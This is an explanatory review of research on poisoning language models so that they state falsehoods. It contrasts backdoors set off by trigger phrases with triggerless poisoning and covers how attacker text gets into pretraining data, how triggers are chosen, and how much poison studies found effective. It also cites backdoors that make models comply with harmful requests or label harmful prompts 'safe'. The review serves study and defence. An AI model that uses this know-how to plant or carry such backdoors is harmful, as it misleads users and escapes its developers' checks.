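# Poisoning a language model to state falsehoods, with a trigger phrase and without one

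## What is a false belief in a language model, and what does a trigger change?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text on the web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker who gets text into that training data may want the model to leak private instructions, produce gibberish, comply with harmful requests or state a particular falsehood as fact.

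Poisoned documents are training texts that an attacker placed to change what a model learns. They can make the model state a falsehood in two ways. In a triggered backdoor, the model states the falsehood only when the prompt contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or other feature that the attacker chose in advance. Without the trigger, the model answers normally. In triggerless poisoning, the model gives the false answer to anyone who asks about the topic.

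### How an attacker's text reaches a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a corpus that can contain trillions of tokens. The pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it a better one by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then, usually, training it further towards the answers that people prefer. Many developers also update an existing model by pretraining it further on newly collected text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) treats this "continual pretraining" as a separate entry point for falsehoods, because new text from the web mixes verified facts with errors and organised misinformation.

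Pretraining data is the easier target for an outsider, because nobody can read all of it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the snapshots that developers download. Carlini's group also showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses that published datasets still point to.

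Wikipedia is only a sliver of a modern corpus, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked instead at comment sections on ordinary websites. They broke the attacker's chance of success into three steps:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(crawler's output keeps it) × P(filters let it through)

In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. The researchers simulated inserting their own text into those comments, and 71.9% of the insertions survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Rule-based, language and quality filters then let through 5.5% of what remained. Together, these rates mean that inserted text would get through on about 0.13% of pages, which is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.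 The estimate is based on a single filtering pipeline, and it may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that the archived page does not show. Text in automated web advertisements, another possible route, never reached the extracted text.

Post-training data is smaller, and companies check it more closely. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues regard attacks on it as more potent but less practical. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on public data is more exposed. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, note that Hugging Face alone hosts more than 100,000 public datasets. They also distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains the model on bad data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a compromised model. An attacker who can only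 place text in the training data is limited to data poisoning.

### Belief as a preference between two answers

Zhang and colleagues asked a model they had poisoned, "Is Texas's area greater than that of California?" The model answered that Texas was slightly smaller, and gave 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Texas is actually much larger, at about 269,000 square miles to California's 164,000.

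To compare such a model with a healthy one, researchers need a measure that moves by degrees. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, so one can take a question q, name one true and one false answer, and ask how the model divides its probability between them:

r(q) = P(false answer | q) / [P(false answer | q) + P(true answer | q)]

If r(q) is 0.05, the model assigns 19 times as much probability to the true answer as to the false one. If r(q) is above 0.5, the false answer is more probable. Here, a model's default belief means the answer it assigns more probability to when the prompt contains no special cue. The two answers have to be full statements ("Texas is larger", "California is larger") rather than "yes" and "no", because the same false belief leads to "no" for "Is Texas larger than California?" and "yes" for "Is California larger than Texas?"

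Churina and colleagues use the same idea on a logarithmic scale. Their measure, ΔLL, is log P(true answer | q) minus log P(false answer | q), so r(q) equals 1 / (1 + e^ΔLL) and is below one half when ΔLL is positive. Each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers score worse than short ones whatever their content. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) correct for this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* by averaging the log probability per token before they compute the ratio.

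They also warn that the formula compares two named answers and does not give the probability that the model will produce the false one. If the false answer has probability 0.02 and the true answer 0.005, r(q) is 0.8, but the model will write something else, such as a refusal or a third answer, 97.5% of the time. A low value also does not guarantee a truthful reply. In three of the model families that Tian and Rizoiu examined, some written responses asserted the planted falsehood although the true answer had scored higher. They found no responses that asserted the true answer when the falsehood had scored higher.

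In this report, as in Sutradhar and Roger's (2026) *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does, whether or not it has any inner conviction. The word "belief" may not be useful even in this sense, since a model might answer differently when a question is rephrased, with nothing stable behind its answers.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests this on 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. A range of models made 16 different judgements or decisions about each case. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number per case from some of these responses and checked whether it could predict the others. For the most capable models, it ranked the unseen responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95%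 of comparisons. It did much worse for weaker models. The result carries over only loosely to settled facts such as the size of Texas, because the questions tested were uncertain ones. Still, it gives some support for speaking of beliefs in strong models, and a reason to be careful about doing so with the small models used in many poisoning experiments. It also supports measuring r(q) over many phrasings.

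Two models with the same r(q) can still differ in how firmly they hold the answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measure "belief depth" by whether a model uses a planted claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles the activity for true statements. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) adds a test of how the model responds to new evidence. An ideal observer would give equal weight to a record of 64 observations and a summary of its counts. Models of 27 to 32 billion parameters could give a stated count of 64 up to five times as much weight as the record itself, so the current answer alone does not predict how easily later evidence will shift it. r(q) is best read as measuring only which answer the model currently prefers.

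### The two goals

Let Q be the set of ordinary ways to ask about a fact, and let q + trigger be the question q with the trigger somewhere in the prompt. The attacker's goals are then:

- **Triggered backdoor:** for every q in Q, r(q) is low and r(q + trigger) is high.
- **Triggerless poisoning:** for every q in Q, r(q) is high.

"Low" here means about as low as in a clean model, so that the backdoored model appears normal. The numbers below are invented to illustrate r(q) for the question "Is Texas larger than California?"

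| Model | Prompt without trigger | Prompt with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Triggered backdoor | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Triggerless poisoning | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The backdoored model differs from the clean one only in the right-hand column, so nobody sees the difference without using the trigger. The triggerless model gives the same wrong answer in both columns. Zhang and colleagues planted their Texas falsehood without a trigger and used triggers only for other attacks, such as making the model produce gibberish. The middle row therefore shows a hypothetical triggered version of their Texas attack.

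Real attacks do not succeed on every phrasing, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a triggered backdoor, they measure this rate on prompts that contain the trigger, and they also test prompts without it to check that the model otherwise behaves normally. For triggerless poisoning, they measure the rate on ordinary prompts. A fair test uses phrasings that did not appear in the poisoned documents, because otherwise a high score might only show that the model memorized particular sentences.

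Fendley and colleagues describe the trigger more generally, as a function T that changes the prompt. T might add a rare string of letters, or recast the sentence in an unusual grammatical form. They also allow an "identity trigger", T(q) = q, which leaves the prompt as it was. If one puts that into the backdoor's goal, the goal contradicts itself, because r(q) would have to be both low and high. An attacker without a trigger has to give up the low r(q) on ordinary questions, and with it the model's normal appearance on the topic. (Some attacks make the topic itself serve as the trigger, which blurs the line.)

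A trigger also has a drawback, since someone has to get it into the prompt. Someone other than the person asking can do this. Zhang and colleagues point out that a website owner could put a trigger in a web page, so that it enters the prompt whenever a chatbot looks the page up.

### Falsehoods with other causes

Poisoning a model is also often confused with retrieval poisoning. Many chatbots search the web or a database before they answer and add what they find to the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants false pages for that search to find, but the model's weights do not change.

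In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not. The experiment also features in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The systems had almost certainly found the page through search, since developers do not retrain and release their chatbots overnight in response to one new page. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) presented the episode as a case of training data poisoning, which the timing makes very unlikely.

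If Germain deletes the page, the source of the false answer is gone, but a falsehood in the weights remains even after every poisoned document has disappeared from the web. Retrieval poisoning can work only if the false text is among the few that the search returns for the question, a condition that *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states formally. An attacker who meets that condition needs very little text. In the experiments of *PoisonedRAG* (2024), adding five false texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. That ratio does not indicate how many documents it takes to change a model's weights.

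Hallucinations, the plausible but false outputs of AI systems, can arise without anyone intending to deceive, as *New sources of inaccuracy* stresses, so a high r(q) alone does not prove poisoning. Experimenters therefore train a matched control, a second model that gets the same training except that true or neutral statements replace the false ones. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capital cities, its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell by 4.39 percentage points. The score of the control, which was trained on true statements, fell by only 0.31 points less, so most of the damage came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

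Someone with access to a model's weights can edit a fact directly instead of training the model on documents. Slocum and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, such as a standard cake-baking temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F. Direct editing worked poorly, often changing one aspect of the fact and leaving the rest inconsistent. Training on documents often produced claims that the model applied in related tasks and defended in argument, although claims that contradicted basic world knowledge remained brittle. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, and an outsider posting on the web would struggle to match that control over the training data. Still, the comparison suggests that an attacker who can only supply text is not limited to the less effective method.

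The word "triggerless" has had other meanings. Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, used it for an attack on text classifiers that inserts no odd word into the input. Their poisoned examples are correctly labelled sentences that resemble one target sentence, which the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also leaves the input unmodified, but its backdoor activates when the network happens to switch off certain neurons while computing an answer. Neither attack meets the triggerless goal defined above, which requires a false answer to any ordinary question about the topic. Tian and Rizoiu's "misinformation without triggers" and the attack that Zhang and colleagues call "belief manipulation" both fit that definition.

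## How does a trigger phrase make a model state a falsehood?

A model learns a triggered backdoor from contrasting examples. Some contain the trigger and end in the false answer. Others, called clean-paired examples, contain the same prompts without the trigger and end in normal answers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of triggered backdoors to 2013 work by Geigel, who hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a particular trigger sequence.

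### How training ties the answer to the trigger

A toy model with two numbers shows why both kinds of example matter. Let t be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. As before, r is the false answer's share of the probability that the model divides between the false and true answers. On a logarithmic scale, suppose that

log [r / (1 − r)] = b + w × t

Here b is the model's ordinary leaning on the question and w is what the trigger adds. In a clean model with r = 0.04, b is about −3.2 and w is 0. Each training example moves these numbers towards the answer it contains, and the step is larger when the model still finds that answer improbable. With η for the step size:

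| Training example | Change in b | Change in w |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present, false answer | +η(1 − r) | +η(1 − r) |
| Trigger absent, true answer | −ηr | 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants r to reach 0.96 when the trigger is present, which requires b + w to be about 3.2. If the training data contains only the triggered examples, b and w each rise by 3.2. This brings b to 0, so r is 0.5 even without the trigger, and the backdoor also affects ordinary prompts. Adding clean-paired examples lowers b whenever it rises and doesn't affect w, so training settles with b near −3.2 and w near 6.4.

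A real network has billions of weights and could in principle memorize each poisoned prompt separately. But a single response to the trigger reduces the error on all of them, so it is the easiest solution to learn, provided that nothing else sets the poisoned examples apart. An experiment in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fits this account. The researchers kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied the number of task types they covered. With only two tasks, inserting the trigger into new tasks lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points. Presumably, the models trained on two poisoned tasks had tied the bad outputs partly to those tasks.

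In pretraining, the rest of the corpus can replace clean-paired examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and needed only 250 poisoned documents. Each began with ordinary text, so even the poisoned documents showed normal behaviour before the trigger. When they attacked fine-tuning instead, they matched every harmful request that had a trigger and a compliant answer with one that had no trigger and a refusal.

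By the same reasoning, genuine web pages that give Texas's true area would probably help an attacker who wants the model to misstate the area only when the trigger phrase is present, because those pages keep b low without changing w. In triggerless poisoning, the same pages hinder the attacker, who needs to raise b.

Researchers know less about what happens inside the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers used pretraining to plant a nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. The network has to detect the trigger, carry a signal through its middle layers and redirect the output at the end. In the middle layers, the signal affects the output but does not look like the model's usual representation of French, so a search for that representation would miss it. Researchers don't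 know whether a trigger for falsehoods works in a similar way.

### Why attackers favour rare strings

In the toy model, w changes only when the training text contains the trigger. A common word like "the" would therefore make a poor trigger. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports that "the" occurs in 93% to 99.5% of conversations in three chat datasets. Almost all of those conversations would show a normal answer after the trigger and push w back down. If the backdoor survived, it would activate constantly and somebody would notice. A meaningless string such as "tq" hardly occurs in ordinary text, so few normal examples counteract the poisoned ones.

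The experimental evidence that rare triggers work better is mixed. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared eight triggers for making GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, give a false answer. The nonsense string "mb" succeeded on 99.8% of prompts, against 86.0% for "Love" and 88.6% for "beautiful". They suggest that a common word is harder to tie to one output because it already has many uses. But in *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found little difference between "make", "xylophone" and a rare Chinese character as triggers for making a model comply with harmful requests.

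One possible explanation is the trigger's position. Tan and colleagues always put the trigger at the very end of the prompt, where a stray "make" is unusual even though the word is common. Li and colleagues inserted theirs at random positions, but they also edited the model's weights directly instead of training it on text, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

### Three measures of a good backdoor

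An attacker wants the trigger to work, and wants nothing else to set it off. The attack success rate measures only the first of these, so Souly and colleagues add two other rates, each of which is also 1 for a perfect backdoor:

- **Clean accuracy:** the share of prompts without the trigger on which the planted behaviour does not appear.
- **Near-trigger accuracy:** the share of prompts with a similar but wrong phrase on which it does not appear.

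A backdoor can have a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy but poor near-trigger accuracy. For example, if the trigger is a three-word phrase, the model may have learned to respond to any one of the words, or to any odd phrase in the same position. Ordinary test questions would not reveal this, because they contain no odd phrases. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a trigger that switched the output from English to German reached an attack success rate of almost 1 without lowering clean accuracy or near-trigger accuracy.

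Clean accuracy has a second meaning, the share of untriggered questions that a model answers correctly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses it this way and reports about 0.88 for the main backdoored models. A small model gets some capital cities wrong with or without a backdoor, so this figure means little without a matched control. Both measures are useful for studying a planted falsehood, because the first shows whether the falsehood has leaked into untriggered answers and the second shows whether the training did more general damage.

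Longer triggers tend to be set off by accident less often. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers made of ordinary words on three models, using 5,000 general queries that should not have activated them. One-word triggers were falsely activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of queries, and five-word triggers on 0.1%. The planted behaviour was leaking data, but longer triggers should also make accidental falsehoods rarer, since several specific words rarely appear together by chance.

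### From "James Bond" to ToxScreen

Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a trigger could work on tasks where it had not appeared in training. They fine-tuned models of up to 11 billion parameters to follow instructions, and put poisoned examples into five of ten training datasets on sentiment and toxicity to teach the models to treat text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 datasets outside the training data, covering products, food, hate speech and other subjects. A 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive when trained with 100 mislabelled poisoned examples, and 55.6% when the 100 poisoned examples were correctly labelled. Accuracy on ordinary text did not fall.

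They also attacked tasks such as translation and summarization, where the poisoned models typically responded to the trigger with a broken fragment, averaging two characters, rather than a false statement.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models from six base models as a test bed for defenses against this kind of attack. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of triggered prompts with the unwanted output, clean-paired prompts with normal output, and ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the mixture in most cases, and 1% or 5% in the rest. For each configuration, they also trained a control without the poisoned examples.

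The triggers range from the single token "pls" to a style of writing, Gen-Z slang. For one trigger, the poisoned prompts contain "the year is 2027" and the clean prompts contain "the year is 2026", so the clean examples include a near-trigger. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate on untriggered prompts in brackets.

| Planted behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
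|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labelling harmful prompts "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Negativity about one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

The results do not follow model size in any simple way. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was the easiest model to make compliant and the hardest to make mislabel prompts. The success rate for one behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another, even in the same model.

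One trigger was also very imprecise. Hughes and colleagues trained models on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, then tested the name itself, which was not in the training data. The name worked, but in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. The clean-paired prompts lacked the trigger, and nothing in them taught the model to tell Biden from Trump.

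### How much of the evidence concerns falsehoods?

None of ToxScreen's four behaviours is a false claim about the world. The closest is labelling a harmful prompt "safe", which is a false claim about the prompt. Souly and colleagues studied gibberish, language switching and compliance. They chose the first two partly because researchers can measure them during pretraining, before the model can follow instructions. Researchers can also measure the ratio r(q) at that stage, so difficulty of measurement is not a strong reason to leave falsehoods out.

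Few published experiments seem to have used a trigger to elicit a false factual answer, though there may be others, for instance on medical claims. Three come close to the attack in question, but each differs from it in an important way.

In the clearest case, *BadEdit*, Li and colleagues made models complete statements about a person's mother tongue with "Hungarian" when the prompt contained "tq". The attack worked on 99.8% of prompts for GPT2-XL and almost 100% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and on 92% and 96% when they paraphrased the prompts. Without the trigger, both models gave the true language a higher probability than Hungarian about 99% of the time, as the unpoisoned models did. The method requires access to the weights, so an attacker who can only supply text cannot use it.

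Li and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 examples and their triggered counterparts, which is closer to data poisoning but did much worse. In GPT2-XL, fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 67%, and the model preferred the true answer on only about 25% of untriggered prompts. In GPT-J, the corresponding figures were 42% and 14%. The falsehood affected so many untriggered prompts that the result resembled triggerless poisoning more than a backdoor. Fifteen examples is very few, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted to them. Still, the result shows that including clean examples doesn't guarantee that the falsehood will be confined to triggered prompts.

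Khilar fine-tuned small models on questions about capital cities in which the user often suggests an answer. Normally the model gives the correct capital, but if the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. For example, if the user suggests Quito as the capital of Peru, the model answers Quito. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Other examples paired correct answers with decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger. On 24 facts kept out of training, the attack success rate was close to 1.00. The trigger makes the model state falsehoods, but only ones the user supplies, so this training alone would not make the model give everyone the same false claim.

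In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used a person's name as the trigger. They fine-tuned 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it mentioned "Bob". For Bob, a city counted as a regional capital if it was the region's largest city, and as lying in the northern hemisphere if it was east of Greenwich.

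The models learned some of these errors much better than others. Mallen and colleagues scored how well the models' final-layer activity separated true statements from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On harder questions about hemispheres, the score fell from 0.87 for Alice to 0.53 for Bob. For capitals it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, and for book authorship it was 0.64 with either name. The researchers conclude that the false labels for capitals and authorship were difficult to learn.

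That may mean known facts are hard to override with a trigger, but the largest city in a region is often its capital, so even a model that had learned Bob's rule perfectly would often answer correctly. The wording is also a problem, because several of the question sets use the form "Does Bob think that ...?" If Bob is wrong about a city, answering "yes" accurately reports his opinion and makes no false claim about the city.

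None of the three experiments puts documents in a pretraining corpus and then tests whether a trigger makes the model state a specific falsehood chosen by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues came close, but their Texas falsehood had no trigger.

### Is a triggered falsehood harder to plant than triggered gibberish?

Better-known facts should need a stronger trigger, because the trigger has to override a fact that the model already knows. In the toy model, the false answer becomes the more likely one only if w is greater than −b. This means w must be greater than 3.2 if r starts at 0.04, and greater than 9.2 if r starts at 0.0001.

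But this cannot be the whole explanation. A clean model also finds random tokens in the middle of ordinary text extremely improbable, probably far more so than the wrong capital of Peru, yet it is easy to poison a model to produce gibberish. Wan and colleagues found that poisoning can also override prior associations. About 100 examples were enough to make models treat "this talentless actor" as a positive phrase.

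A more plausible difference is how much the model has to learn. Gibberish is the same response to every prompt, and language switching and compliance use abilities the model already has. Tan and colleagues trained models to respond to triggered harmful requests with the single word "Sure", and some of them then wrote harmful answers that were not in the training data. But to state a particular falsehood, the model has to learn the claim from the poisoned data and produce it only when the trigger and the right topic occur together. Khilar's backdoor, which only had to make the model agree with the user, worked almost perfectly, while Mallen and colleagues' models had to work out wrong answers by a new rule and sometimes failed. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

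Li and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, since they used the same editing method and the same triggers for two tasks in GPT2-XL. One task was to label film reviews as negative, and the other was the false claim about mother tongues. When they split the edit into five batches, every trigger succeeded on more than 85% of prompts in both tasks. With only two batches, the tasks came apart:

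| Trigger | Negative label (% success) | False mother tongue (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| mb | 100 | 76 |
| Descartes | 100 | 63 |
| Embourgeoisement | 100 | 28 |
| Veracity | 95 | 6 |
| Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany | 100 | 0 |
| Love | 6 | 0 |

The false claim also needed about 15 examples, while ten were enough for the reviews. So the falsehood was noticeably harder to plant only when the attack was weak. It is an open question whether the same holds for poisoned documents, because weight editing acts directly on the places where the model seems to store facts.

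There is also some evidence that a model retains its knowledge when a trigger makes it state a falsehood. Mallen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to identify true statements in prompts that mentioned Alice. The same probes mostly still identified the truth in prompts that mentioned Bob, which the models had learned to answer falsely. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. The probes were most reliable in the middle layers, and in later layers they sometimes matched the false output. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applies the same test to recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time.

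If planted backdoors behave like this, the trigger changes the model's output without erasing what it has learned. An attacker would then not need to make the falsehood consistent with everything else the model has learned about Texas, which is a large part of the difficulty of poisoning without a trigger.

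## How does poisoning without a trigger change a model's default answer?

Without a trigger, an attacker's documents compete directly with the genuine ones about the same topic, so the model's default answer depends on both.

### Competition between true and false statements

In the toy model of the previous section, a false statement without a trigger raises b, the model's ordinary leaning, by η(1 − r), and a true one lowers it by ηr. If a fraction f of the statements about a fact are false, the average change in b per statement is

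f × η(1 − r) − (1 − f) × ηr = η(f − r)

This is positive when r is below f and negative when r is above f, so with enough training r settles at f. The model then reproduces the proportion of false statements in its data, and its default answer becomes false only if the false statements outnumber the true ones.

The formula does not include documents about other subjects. If 900 web pages say Texas is larger than California and an attacker adds 100 that say the opposite, r approaches 0.1, whether the rest of the corpus holds a million documents or a billion. If the attacker instead writes 100 false pages about a village that only 25 other pages mention, r approaches 0.8. A topic with so few reliable documents is a data void, where the same number of false pages raises r much more.

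In real models, unlike in the formula, statements compete only to the extent that they affect the same prompts. An encyclopedia's table of state areas mainly trains a model to complete tables, and it helps the model answer "Is Texas larger than California?" only if the model generalizes from the table to the question. A false document that discusses the comparison directly may compete with few true statements, even when the fact is well known.

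Models also tend to prefer correct answers when their training data contains contradictory ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines this with data in which each problem appears twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied frequencies would give the correct answer half of the probability. The models gave it 5 percentage points more than half when the wrong answers were haphazard, but 7 points less than half when the wrong answers followed a pattern that the models could learn. The preference for correct answers therefore seems to depend on errors being haphazard, and an attacker can choose errors that follow a pattern.

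Ordinary mistakes also dilute each other because they differ. If half of the statements about a fact are correct and the rest are split evenly among five different errors, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 10%. An attacker who repeats a single falsehood avoids this dilution.

Slocum and colleagues found little sign that models give more weight to documents that look reliable, though they cite earlier work suggesting that models do. They rewrote their synthetic documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or absent, and the model accepted the planted claim to the same extent each time. Replacing technical language with everyday wording made the model accept the claim somewhat less.

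### False comparisons in pretraining

The Texas falsehood was one of 50 false comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining. Two others were that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest and that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. They also planted 50 product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and chose the favoured product at random. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with two opposing answers. The researchers put 40 of the questions in the poisoned documents with the attacker's answer and kept the other ten for testing.

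The researchers trained five models, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens. The poisoned documents were short dialogues in the chat formats of five existing models. None of these formats matched the one the researchers later used in post-training, since a real attacker would not know it. After post-training the models on clean data, they compared the probabilities of the two answers to each test question.

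In both kinds of comparison, the poisoned models consistently favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did. They had learned to apply this preference beyond the sentences in the poison. For example, when asked a new question about high-volume printing before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model called Epson's printers capable but then recommended HP's, citing print quality and ink management.

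The models were trained on a large amount of poison, 100 million tokens, which covered only 4,000 questions, so each question must have appeared many times. Direct comparisons between Mont Blanc and Everest are probably much rarer in ordinary text. The models had also learned less than fully trained ones, because they had gone through only about 5% of the usual training. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. If a model has learned a fact only weakly, poisoning should change its answer more easily.

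Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment on smaller models with three of the product comparisons, and varied the amount of poison. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each comparison and kept 20 for testing. Clean models preferred the attacker's brand on 52% to 55% of the test questions, about what one would expect when neither brand is known to be better. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning added to this rate before post-training, by the share of training tokens that were poison.

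| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |

Larger models appear more sensitive to the smallest share of poisoned data, 0.001%, but they also trained on more text. At that share, the smallest model's training data included about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest model's about 520,000. At 0.1%, the effect levelled off at around 20 points for every model size. Even then, the models preferred the other brand on more than a quarter of the test questions, although the attacker's preferred answer contradicted no established fact.

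Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the 19-point shift in the largest model to 2.6 points, much weaker persistence than Zhang and colleagues describe. The poison's format may affect how much of the shift remains. Graf and colleagues also tried poisoned text without dialogue labels. It worked about as well as the chat format before fine-tuning, but afterwards it had no effect on the largest model's chat answers. The differences are small, but they would be expected if a claim learned from one kind of text carries over only partly to another.

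### Varying the proportion of false statements

Churina and colleagues tested the competition more directly by controlling the proportion of true and false statements about the same facts. They took four Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that already had broad factual knowledge and continued pretraining them only on passages about 52 well-established facts. Some passages gave the correct answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic prose.

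Afterwards, the researchers asked about the facts in many formats and classified each written answer as correct, false or ambiguous. Ambiguous answers, which matched neither option, typically made up 25% to 35% of the total. The last column of the table excludes them, assuming a constant 30% share, to show how the remaining answers split between correct and false.

| False share of the training passages | False share of all answers | Estimated false share of unambiguous answers |
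|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The researchers report a figure of over 55% in their abstract for false shares of 50% or more, but their detailed results exceed 55% only at a false share of 90%.

The last column stays fairly close to the first, as the formula r = f predicts. It is somewhat lower than predicted at the higher shares, perhaps because the models strongly favored the true answers at the start. The formula holds only on average, since the answers to some questions flipped completely while others hardly changed. If r had been 0.1 on every question, the true answer would have stayed ahead on all of them.

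The share of wrong preferences often stayed level for long stretches of training and then rose quickly. When all the passages were false, a visible change came after about 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues interpret this pattern as a threshold below which a false association remains latent.

Part of the abruptness could come from the measure, however, because a preference can weaken for a long time before it reverses. In their experiments with false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu divided the poisoned facts in a 0.5-billion-parameter model into those on which the model still preferred the true capital and those on which it did not. In the first group, the average preference for the false capital had risen from the equivalent of r = 0.00000001 to 0.46. In the second, it had risen from a similarly tiny value to 0.57. Counting flipped answers would put the two groups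 in opposite categories, although training had shifted their preferences almost equally.

Churina and colleagues looked for the change inside the network by estimating which answer the 3-billion-parameter model favoured after each of its 36 layers. On one question, the poisoned model favoured "cheetah" as the fastest animal through most of the network, then switched to "tiger" in roughly the last ten layers. Across all 52 questions, the damage was also clearest in the late layers, while the middle layers varied widely. This suggests that poisoning without a trigger, like a triggered backdoor, may leave some of the original knowledge in place. In some cases the researchers could restore the correct preference by copying activity from a clean model into a late layer. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived, because the copied activity could have supplied the answer.

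These results call for caution mainly because the models were trained only on text about 52 contested facts, whereas a developer updating a model would use mostly unrelated documents. Later in training, many of the models' explanations turned into fragments or loops, and one model wrote "5 × 6 = 25" ten times in a row. Some of the wrong answers may therefore reflect general damage to the models as well as a new belief. The false shares in the table are percentages of the passages about the contested facts, so they do not imply that an attacker would need to control 50% or 90% of a whole corpus.

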